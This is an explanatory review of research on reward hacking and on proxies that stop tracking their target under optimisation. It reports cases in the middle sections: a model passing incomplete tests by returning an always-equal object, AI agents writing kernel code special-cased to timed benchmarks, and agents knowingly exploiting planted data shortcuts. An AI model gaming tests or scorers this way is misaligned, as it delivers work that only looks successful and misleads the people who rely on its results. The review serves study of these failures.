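Suppose readers' understanding of an explanation L words long is T = 80 − (L − 400)²/2000, on a scale of 0 to 100. A 100-word text scores 35, a 400-word text scores 80, and longer texts score lower because readers get lost. The model begins by writing texts spread evenly between 100 and 400 words. In this range, understanding always rises with length, and the correlation between them is 0.97. A judge that rewards only length will closely match readers' understanding when developers check it on these texts. But training against this judge pushes the texts past 400 words. At 700 words, understanding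 is back to 35, while the judge's score has kept rising.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this pattern. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that some original policy (a system's way of choosing actions) produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the original policy did. This definition excludes scores that were never correlated with the target and sets a clear threshold for failure.

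One test is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers. The true aim is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when the self-driving cars are trained to maximise average speed, they block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves fast while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. Ordinary drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp, so the original data did not show that speed would be misleading there.

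Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five test environments. The figures below are median true rewards over five runs, with no penalty for moving away from the original policy. Higher is better, and rewards in different rows are on different scales.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Original policy | After optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Measures average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 |
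| Pandemic restrictions | Omits some political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the price of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Language model training | Uses a small, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

In the language model experiment, the "true" reward came from a larger reward model, not from people. The researchers found that enough optimisation could exploit this larger model too, so it is only a better proxy.

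They also proved how much improvement a proxy guarantees. Let r be its correlation with the true reward under the original policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

where χ² measures how far behaviour has moved. To compute it, divide the new probability of each outcome by its old probability, subtract 1, and average the results over the new behaviour. In the length example, √(1 − r²) is 0.25. If the model writes only texts of 350 to 400 words, each is six times as likely as before, so χ² is 5. Average length rises by 1.44 standard deviations, and the formula guarantees that understanding rises by at least 0.91. The actual rise is 1.09. For 700-word texts the formula guarantees nothing, because the original model never wrote any.

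A better proxy delays the problem but rarely removes it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over all possible policies, only trivial proxies meet this condition, such as one that gives everything the same score. This means that for any other proxy, some change in policy would raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, but not that training will find that change. As the 350-to-400-word case shows, limited optimisation of a flawed proxy can help a lot.

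Sometimes a system recovers from the breakdown because it keeps receiving feedback. Shah and colleagues put an agent in a simulated forest where it earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was still bad at chopping, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cleared the whole forest, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still drove the trees to extinction, and later feedback could not bring them back.

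### Missing the scorer's rule, or learning its errors

A model that judges readers' understanding badly may still predict the judge well, or it may be following a cue that doesn't predict the judge either. If it has learned the judge's errors, it needs a better judge, but if its cue fails to predict the judge, the feedback already contains evidence the model isn't using.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of unused evidence. The benchmark has 20 text games with hidden, often counterintuitive rules. Agents play each game repeatedly and keep some record of earlier attempts, but the models' weights don't change. In a game called Poisoner, the agent picks dishes for a king and sees whether he accepts them. The menu changes between attempts, but the rule behind his tastes stays the same.

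In one run, GPT-5 Mini served the dish at the top of the menu at all three banquets in the second, third and fifth attempts. The king accepted some of these dishes and rejected others, but the agent still wrote a policy in its saved notes of always serving the dish in the same position. In another run, Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted in the first two attempts and concluded that sourness didn't matter. When the king then accepted a dish that wasn't hot, the model ruled out temperature too and tested saltiness next.

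Menu position is easy to read and repeat, but the feedback contradicted it. Li and colleagues chose these runs to illustrate two ways of using feedback, and did not measure how often either occurs. Their broader evidence comes from ten such games, where six of seven models improved more slowly when the visible details changed than when the same version repeated. Claude Sonnet 5's gain fell from 4.90 points per attempt to 2.23, and Claude Opus 5's from 4.10 to 3.51. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since an agent that replays an identical game can also benefit from memorising its details.

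An agent can also adopt a rule that prevents it from finding evidence that the rule is wrong. In GemForge, players combine gems to make more valuable ones. One agent tried a single combination of second-tier gems, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. Before the fifth attempt, the method that rewrites the agent's prompt added an instruction never to combine second- or third-tier gems. This ruled out combinations the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked. The agent scored 83 on the fifth attempt, the same as on the third and fourth.

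In a programming experiment by Beigi and colleagues, a model trained on incomplete tests learned to pass them with faulty programs. This is the best-documented case of a model learning the scorer's errors. One trick was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeded. By the end of training, about 65% of the model's programs passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones.

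The researchers asked the model whether each finished program was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and whether there was a concrete way it could pass without solving its task. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The grades for judging correctness crossed a fixed threshold at about training step 27, those for predicting test results at step 47, and those for explaining loopholes at step 103. Sustained hacking, with hacks making up at least a quarter of the programs, began only at about step 164.

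High grades also predicted which versions of the model would soon start hacking. Beigi and colleagues counted how often the model got at least 4 on all three questions about a known hack. Among versions that hacked less than 5% of the time, the hack rate twenty steps later was about 5% for those with a low count and 37% for those with a high count.

Larger models learned more about the tests and hacked more. The model with 1.5 billion parameters got high grades on all three questions for 10% of known hacks, and 8% of its own programs were hacks. The figures were 62% and 48% for 7 billion parameters, and 78% and 65% for 14 billion. But models that could describe more loopholes did not always use more of them. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got high grades on all three questions for 82% of known hacks, the highest share in these comparisons, but only 48%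 of its own programs were hacks.

These grades are weaker evidence of accurate prediction than they may seem. The graders rewarded clear, specific answers and were told not to use the test results, so a confident but wrong verdict could get a high grade. This may be why the correctness grades rose by step 27 although the model still defended most known hacks as correct at step 40. In addition, every program behind the combined count passed the incomplete tests and failed the complete ones, so a model could do very well by always answering "the tests would accept this, but it's wrong" and naming a loophole, even if it couldn't tell which programs the tests would reject.

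Other results don't depend on the grades in the same way. When the researchers removed the patterns of internal activity associated with high grades, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary programming questions fell only from 61% to 59%. But more programs then failed even the incomplete tests.

Correcting the scorer reduced the hacking faster than it removed what the model had learned. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model could still explain the known hacks about as well as before. When they brought back the incomplete tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps. It had taken 164 steps to appear the first time.

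## Does success inside the loop predict success on new cases?

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied optimisation against a learned reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the standard reference on scores that rise while their target does not. In 2026, researchers compared results inside the loop with results on cases, or from scorers, that the loop never used. The findings ranged from large gains on new cases to a fall in accuracy from 40% to zero.

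### The same test on new cases

Speed is a convenient target because a computer can measure it almost without error. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) speed up kernels for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, a model rewrote the best version so far. The software timed the new version on a few configurations (problem sizes and settings), checked its answers, and kept it if the overall score rose. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final kernel on one configuration the loop had never used.

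In 53 of 65 runs, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting version on the configurations inside the loop. In 16 of those 53 runs, the kernel was less than 5% faster on the held-out configuration or gave wrong answers there. The task descriptions required code that worked for any setting, and nobody had asked the models to favour the timed configurations.

| Task and model | Speed inside the loop | Speed on the held-out configuration | Reason for the difference |
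|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, a step in cryptographic proofs (Claude Opus 4.7) | 8.14× | 0.90× | Fast code only for degree 2, the degree of every timed case |
| 3D Fourier transform (GPT-5.5) | 2.95× | 0.23× | Fast code for a timed size, very slow code for other sizes |
| Carry-less multiplication (Claude Opus 4.7) | 2.10× | 0.34× | A faster subroutine that overloads the chip when the kernel uses it more often |
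| Lookup proof (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 36.5× | Wrong answers | A wrong constant in code that the loop never ran |
| Wave simulation (Claude Opus 4.7) | 1.26× | 1.00× | The starting kernel was already near the hardware's limit |

A speed of 0.90× means the new kernel ran at 90% of the original's speed. Kernels can read their settings while they run, so a model can write fast code for the settings timed in the loop and leave slow code for the rest. In the sumcheck task, Claude Opus 4.7 described degree 2 as "the benchmark case" when it wrote the fast code.

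The multiplication kernel contains no such special case. The model rewrote a shared subroutine that the kernel uses 3 times per thread in the timed mode and 15 times in the held-out mode. With 15 uses, the kernel needs more fast memory than the chip has. The held-out mode never appears in the model's ten rounds of reasoning. A kernel can therefore become tuned to the timed cases just because the model gets no feedback from the others.

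Gallego examined all 16 failures and attributed nine to tuning for the timed configurations, two to incorrect code that the loop never ran, and three to strategies that suited the loop's data. The other two kernels, like the wave simulation, had no room to improve, so they are not failures of learning. The count of 37 successes also needs correcting, because three task descriptions mistakenly disclosed the held-out configuration and four of the successful kernels contained code written specially for it. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated those tasks, the special code that depended on them disappeared. One kernel's held-out speed fell from 2.31× to 0.68×, although the overall pass rate hardly changed.

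The experiment used one run per task and model, one type of chip and one held-out configuration per task, so it is better evidence of how such failures arise than of how often they occur. When Gallego repeated three of the Claude runs, two ended as before (one of them with different special-case code), but the gain on the multiplication task did not recur. Many successes held up under large changes. For example, some kernels on the lookup task ran 4.8 to 27 times as fast even when the held-out configuration used different arithmetic.

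In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted misleading shortcuts in the data, so they knew in advance how a program could raise its score without predicting new cases any better. Seven AI agents received a training set and a public test set, and worked on a program to raise its public test score. The researchers then scored the same program on a hidden set without the shortcuts.

In one task, the rows come from entities, which could be customers, and the value to predict is

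y = β·x + b + noise

where x is a list of 50 features, β is the same for everyone, and b is an offset that differs between customers and has nothing to do with their features. The public test contains the same customers as the training set, so averaging each customer's past values recovers b. The hidden set contains only new customers, whose offsets nobody can predict. In another task, the public test contains near-copies of training rows, complete with the same answers. In a third, the labels are coin flips, so an honest program can only expect 50% accuracy.

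Two judge models examined each run and concluded in 57.1% of their verdicts that the agent had exploited a shortcut. The rate was 82.5% for the customer task, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. In the first two tasks, programs that the judges called reward hacking had a median error 1.005 higher on the hidden set than on the public set, while the difference for the other programs was 0.012. But the judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so this shows only that their verdicts agree with the scores.

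Whether averaging by customer is cheating is debatable. The agents were told to raise the public score, and a business that expects its current customers to return would want a program that uses their past data. But half the runs included a warning against these shortcuts, and the hacking rate only fell from 60.2% to 54.0%. A further judge found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges called hacking. These agents may well have been able to build a program that works for new customers. Their public scores were high because they chose not to, which is a different failure from learning the wrong rule by accident.

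### When the scorer's errors carry over

Testing a model on new cases reveals little if the same faulty judge scores its answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, such as mentioning a particular side effect. A judge model determined which criteria each answer met, and the reward was their share of the total weight. For each subject, the researchers trained the model twice, changing only the judge. They then had both the training judge and a panel of three stronger models score answers to questions outside the training set.

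Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, the whole panel rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as training judge | GPT-OSS-120B as training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers (medicine, science) | 82.9%, 75.8% | 92.1%, 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
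| New credits that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply on these unseen questions, so a test with new questions and the old judge would have looked like a success. The panel's scores rose much less and levelled off. Agreement with the panel before training did little to predict this gap. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria in the untrained model's answers, but by the end of training the panel rejected most of the new credits it gave. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine.

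Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated an implied claim as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a related claim in place of the right one. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges.

Even a judge that applies the rubric well can reward worse answers. The panel of three models compared answers from the original medical model with answers from the version trained with the stronger judge. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

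Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics are part of the cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% covered errors or unwanted content. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the weights. The panel without a rubric also has its own preferences, and may favor short answers too much. However, the number of incorrect claims also rose during training, so length alone probably doesn't explain the panel's choices.

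Even truthful feedback can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose a robot's push moves a cube either 10 or 30 centimetres, each half the time, and never 20. A judge sees the result and reports which of two guesses was closer. A guess of 10 beats a guess of 20 when the cube moves 10 and loses when it moves 30, so each wins half the time. The same is true of 20 against 30 and 10 against 30.

Bradley–Terry training, a standard way to learn from comparisons, gives each option i a positive number pᵢ and fits

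P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Every pair splits evenly, so the best fit gives all three options the same number. If we read these numbers as probabilities, the cube has a one-in-three chance of moving 20 centimetres, which never happens. More comparisons would only reinforce this result.

The comparisons do contain enough information to find the right answer. A guess of 10 beats a guess of 20 only when the cube moves 10, so its 50% win rate is the probability of that outcome. Likewise, the win rate of 30 against 20 is the probability that the cube moves 30, which is also 50%. The probability that it moves 20 is therefore zero. A learner can work this out only if it knows how the judge decides, and Bradley–Terry training does not use that information.

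*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in a simulated robot task with 12 possible outcomes. The researchers simulated each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, which gave them the exact probability of every outcome. Initially, their language model's estimates of the probability of a hazard, such as dropping the cube, were off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

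They then trained copies of the model in different ways. For pushes whose result was uncertain, the table shows how much probability each copy gave to outcomes that never occurred in the 80 runs. Where there are two figures, they come from two runs with different feedback.

| Training | Probability on outcomes that never occurred |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.8% |
| Bradley–Terry, 64 comparisons per push | 39.0%, 43.1% |
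| The same comparisons, with knowledge of the judge's rule | 0.5%, 0.6% |
| The actual outcomes | 0.4% |

The distortion carried over almost unchanged to new pushes, where Bradley–Terry training put about 40 percentage points more probability on such outcomes than the method that knew the judge's rule. The distortion was already 33.1% with 16 comparisons per push and stayed near 37.9% with 64 or more. The researchers had calculated 37.9% as the optimum for Bradley–Terry before training.

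The practical harm was smaller than one would expect from these numbers. The model's most likely outcome was still right about as often as before. A robot that kept the risk threshold suited to the starting model wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%, but choosing a new threshold removed most of the resulting loss. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible. When Shi and colleagues excluded them and retrained, the excess was still about 29 points, but the average loss in the value of the robot's decisions fell below one point.

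These results come from one small model, one simulated task and one type of judge. Shi and colleagues also did not test training that keeps the model close to a reference model, as common preference-tuning methods do. The size of the distortion may therefore not apply to chatbots, but the three-outcome example shows that the cause is not limited to robots.

### When training changes which policy appears

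In these cases, the model learned something in training that suited the feedback. Training can also change which of its existing behaviours a model uses, without changing its abilities. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model to show this clearly in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

The researchers first taught Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob. The model was given multiple-choice science questions, each with a tag, A or B, in front. Alice answered questions tagged A correctly and refused those tagged B, and Bob did the reverse. After this stage, the model started its answers as Alice or as Bob about equally often. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to questions tagged A, without rewarding either name.

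The model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions tagged A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on questions tagged B fell from 40% to zero. The underlying questions were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. When the researchers trained it on tag B instead, it answered as Bob, and its accuracy on tag A collapsed.

A simple model explains the takeover. Let w_A and w_B be the shares of answers that come from Alice and Bob, and let r_A and r_B be their average rewards in training. If the characters themselves stay fixed and training adjusts only the shares, by following the gradient of expected reward with the usual softmax weights, then

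d/dt ln(w_A/w_B) = 2 w_A w_B (r_A − r_B)

Alice's share grows as long as she earns more than Bob, whatever either does on other questions. Suppose Carol were also present and answered questions that have either tag. She would earn exactly as much as Alice in training on tag A. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that among equally rewarded policies, the one with the larger initial share pulls ahead, so Carol would pull ahead of Alice only if Carol's initial share were larger.

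Another version used year labels, with characters that answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. Training on 2025 questions fixed the refusals for 2025, and training on 2026 questions then fixed those for 2026. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, even though each update looked like a success. It could not have risen, because none of the characters answered 2027 questions, so training had no better one to select.

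This experiment shows that a model can improve on its training cases while getting worse on practically identical ones, with no loss of ability. The result held for three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the tags. Barzdukas and colleagues put the conflicting behaviours into the model on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. They also say that the failures in their models may not resemble natural ones.

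*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, an abstract on the website of the ICLR machine-learning conference, describes the same mechanism and experiments in almost the same words. It is very likely another version of the same work, so it shouldn't count as an independent finding.

### Gains that carried over

Large gains can also carry over to a very different subject. Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, trained four small language models to answer questions by searching through articles about invented people. A program generated the articles, about 55,000 questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?", and the correct answers. The researchers then tested the models on six other sets of questions, five about the real world and one about a mirror version of it.

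All four models improved on all six question sets. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and from 16.2 to 35.4 on FRAMES, a harder set. The score measures, from 0 to 100, how well the words of an answer match the correct one. Facts about invented people don't help with these questions, so the models must have learned something more general. They may have learned to split a question into steps, or just to use the search tool, which worked the same way in training and testing.

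One pair of test sets helps separate searching from remembering. One set has questions about real things, and the other has matching questions about made-up things, which no model can have memorised. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.6 on the real version and 15.6 on the made-up one. After training, it scored 39.1 and 40.6, so familiar facts no longer gave it an advantage. Phi-4-mini also improved on both versions, but it still scored several points higher on the real one.

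Kabra and colleagues also trained models on the same number of questions about real Wikipedia articles. These models did better on test sets based on the same 2018 version of Wikipedia. The lead shrank for every model on test sets from more recent versions, and it disappeared for the two Qwen models.

Reinforcement learning in one environment usually helps much less in another. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in five environments: online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items as in Minecraft (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average score in each environment after training in one of them.

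| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The 7B model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the other four. A 3B model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. The averages for the other environments combine large gains and large losses. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, while training on BabyAI lowered it by 18.3.

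The agents did well on harder tasks within the same environment. Training the 7B model only on the easier half of WebShop raised its score on the harder half from 17.4 to 77.5. Both halves use the same search box, buttons and page layout, so this tests whether the agent can handle longer or less obvious purchases, but not whether it could shop on a different site.

In a hotel-pricing simulation, a language model also did well on new cases close to the training ones. It edited a table of prices after reading summaries of how its prices differed from a benchmark policy's at different times and levels of demand or stock. It did not see the benchmark's individual prices or any revenue figures. On 5,000 new episodes from the same simulator, its policy earned 108.47 per available room and the benchmark earned 108.75. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.69 to 0.15, includes zero.

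The content of the feedback mattered, since revenue fell to 94.30 when the summaries were shuffled so that they no longer described the right situations. But a simple mechanical correction based on the summaries earned 107.90, so most of the gain did not need a language model. A third method, which used a decision tree, matched the benchmark's prices more closely on two measures but earned only 98.91, so similarity to the benchmark's prices was a poor basis for choosing a method.

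### What separates the successes from the failures

Averaging these results into one failure rate makes no sense because they measure different things. The 16 of 53 in Gallego's experiment are kernels. The 57% from Prasad and colleagues is a share of verdicts on agents that faced a planted shortcut, and the 65% from Mahmoud and colleagues is a share of criteria that a judge had just started to credit. Comparisons within each experiment are more informative because fewer things vary at once.

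More cases protect against luck, and Gallego worked out how many a loop would need for a firm guarantee. Suppose a loop gives k bits of feedback in total, for example one bit per round for "better" or "worse". For any given set of random choices by the model, at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ different programs can ever come up, and they don't depend on which test cases someone happens to draw. If the cases are N independent draws, then with probability at least 1 − β no program's measured average exceeds its true average by more than

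r = B √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N)

where B is the range of possible scores on one case. For ten rounds of one-bit feedback and 95% confidence, keeping r to a tenth of the range takes about 530 cases. If the loop returns detailed timings, it takes about 67,000. The worked example has three. This guarantee covers the worst strategy imaginable, and most of the kernels carried over with far fewer cases, but it shows how little a high score on three configurations can prove by itself.

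Adding more cases does not help if they all have the same gap. A thousand timed configurations of degree 2 would still leave the code for degree 3 untested. Likewise, going from 16 to 1,024 comparisons per push did not remove the distortion that Shi and colleagues found, because the training method was optimizing for the wrong answer. In BAITBENCH, the share of verdicts that found reward hacking fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, perhaps because larger datasets make the honest pattern easier to find. In the customer task, which did not follow this trend, looking up the customer remained the easiest way to get a high score even with more data.

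Adding varied cases helps when a shortcut fails on them, but it can hurt when a shortcut solves them. In the fictional worlds, questions with long chains of relationships produced most of the transfer. Kabra and colleagues report that transfer got worse when questions also described a person by unusual attributes, because agents could paste the whole question into the search box and find the right article in one step. The agents then stopped breaking questions into parts, which they need to do to answer real questions.

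Adding a second environment had mixed effects in the experiments by Xi and colleagues. The 7B model scored 38.3 on WebShop after training on TextCraft, but 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. Order also mattered, since training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order did, perhaps because BabyAI is easier to start with. Training on all five environments together worked well in all five, but left no unseen environment for testing transfer.

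How close new cases are to those inside the loop depends more on what they require of the model than on their subject. The fictional worlds share no facts with Wikipedia, yet both require an agent to search, read and search again. A kernel performs the same mathematical task for degree 2 and degree 3, but it can run entirely different code for each. Xi and colleagues similarly explain the 7B model's gain from SearchQA to WebShop by noting that both reward good search queries.

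Xi and colleagues attribute the 7B model's drop on WebShop after BabyAI training to the agent's dependence on the list of available actions that BabyAI supplies at every step. Explanations like this are easier to find after the results than before. The same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so although dependence on the list may be part of the explanation, we can't use it alone to predict which models will lose from the training and which will gain.

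The evidence is cleanest for scorer error, because Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the judge. With the stronger judge, overall quality, as judged without a rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. An accurate scorer is not enough, however. Gallego's software timed the kernels accurately and checked their answers, but the feedback covered only the configurations inside the loop.

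The effect of more optimisation depends on that error. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark outside the training data, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. Some of the kernels changed more abruptly. Their speeds inside and outside the loop rose together until a round introduced special-case code, and then the held-out result got worse.

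The training judge's score did not show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal in the trained model's own probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same answers were without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric what the rubric would have prompted. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. Each setting was run only once, so the signal's reliability is not yet clear.

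## Do consistent choices show that the right rule was learned?

A judge model can give consistent verdicts without having learned the right rule. Developers may still treat consistency as a sign that it has, because consistency is much easier to measure than accuracy on new cases, which requires correct answers that can be expensive or impossible to get. A developer can ask the judge the same question twice, or show it two explanations in the opposite order, and see whether the verdict changes. This doesn't require knowing which explanation is better.

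### Three kinds of consistency

Repeatability means giving the same verdict when an identical question is repeated. Invariance means giving the same verdict when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of the instructions or the order of the options. Coherence means that choices between different options are consistent with one another. Its best-known condition is transitivity, which requires a chooser that prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C.

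The table compares four ways of choosing which of two explanations readers will understand better. It assumes that the texts appear in random order and that random errors are independent.

| How the chooser decides | Same choice on a repeat | Same choice after swapping the order | Transitive on three texts | Right on cue-conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
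| Always picks the text shown first | 100% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| Judges understanding, with 10% random error | 82% | 82% | 91% | 90% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

A model that chooses between texts by length passes every consistency test, including transitivity, because lengths can be ranked. Even a model that chooses at random looks fairly coherent, since six of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choices among three texts are transitive.

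Real judge models can also be repeatable without being accurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judge models. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges tested for it, at 0.992 out of 1. But when it saw pairs in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time. On questions with objectively correct answers, its agreement with the right answer was only 0.289, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable, at 0.977, but its agreement was 0.841. The researchers ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so high repeatability is even weaker evidence of accuracy here than usual.

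Length was a much smaller problem than position for these judges. The correlation between a difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01 for all 21 judges. However, Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions and warn against assuming the same result for others.

A judge also has to change its verdict when quality changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured this sensitivity separately, using small edits that alter the property under test. Judges with high invariance averaged 0.945 on that measure but only 0.319 on sensitivity. The researchers also found that an attempt to remove a length cue from RewardBench, a collection of test pairs, had reversed the cue. RewardBench's designers had required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, which favors any judge that prefers short answers.

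A model's choices can be almost perfectly coherent even when its preferences are arbitrary. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. The models ranked investments transitively and almost never chose one that was worse than another on both counts. But moving an option within the menu, or adding a clearly inferior third one, could change the value a model attached to that option. All the models avoided risk, to different degrees. The researchers then trained an open model to have attitudes to risk that they specified, and its choices closely matched each target. Coherent choices therefore can't show whether a model has learned its user's attitude to risk or someone else's.

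### Brunswik's lens model

Psychologists faced the same problem with human judgment long before language models. In the 1950s, Egon Brunswik proposed the lens model to describe how people judge things they can't see directly, such as how well a job applicant will perform. People rely on cues like test scores and references, which relate to the true outcome independently of how people use them.

To apply the model, a researcher fits two linear regressions on the same cues. One predicts the true outcome (the criterion) and the other predicts the person's judgments. The lens model equation then breaks down the person's accuracy:

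r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

| Term | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Achievement | Correlation between the judgments and the criterion |
| R_e | Environmental predictability | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion |
| R_s | Response consistency | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgments |
| G | Matching | Correlation between the predictions of the two regressions |
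| C | Unmodelled agreement | Correlation between the errors of the two regressions |

The equation follows from splitting the criterion and the judgment each into a predicted part and an error. With everything in standard units, the judgment is R_s times its prediction plus √(1−R_s²) times its error, and the criterion has the same form with R_e. Regression errors are uncorrelated with the cues, so when we multiply the two expressions and average, only the product of the predictions and the product of the errors remain.

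Suppose the cues for judging an explanation are its length, its number of examples and its use of headings. Let R_e = 0.8 and C = 0, and compare two judges:

| Judge | R_s | G | Achievement | Achievement if R_s were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, with wrong weights | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Less consistent, with nearly right weights | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The less consistent judge is three times as accurate. When C = 0, achievement can't exceed R_e·R_s, because G is at most 1. This ceiling is 0.76 for the consistent judge and 0.48 for the other. Consistency sets the ceiling, but how close a judge gets to it depends on the weights. Perfect consistency would therefore make the less consistent judge much more accurate but would hardly help the consistent one.

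Response consistency is also different from repeatability. Suppose a judge rewards headings in long texts and penalises them in short ones. It could give the same verdict every time and still have a low R_s, since no weighted sum of the cues captures this rule. If readers really do respond to headings this way, the judge's accuracy appears in C. (The cues can also be features of a network's internal activity.)

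*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers on human judgment, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, response consistency 0.80 and environmental predictability 0.79. Across environments, achievement correlated more strongly with matching (0.77) than with response consistency (0.52). Consistency and matching were also correlated (0.42), so, at least in people, consistency is weak evidence of a rule with good weights.

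Consistent choices are only weak evidence that the right rule was learned. After researchers adjusted for how predictable the tasks were, experts applied their rules more consistently than novices, but their weights were no better and their judgments were no more accurate. Replacing people with linear models of their own judgments would have raised average achievement from 0.55 to about 0.64, because a model applies a person's weights without random variation. That estimate comes from the same data used to fit the models, so it may be too high for new cases.

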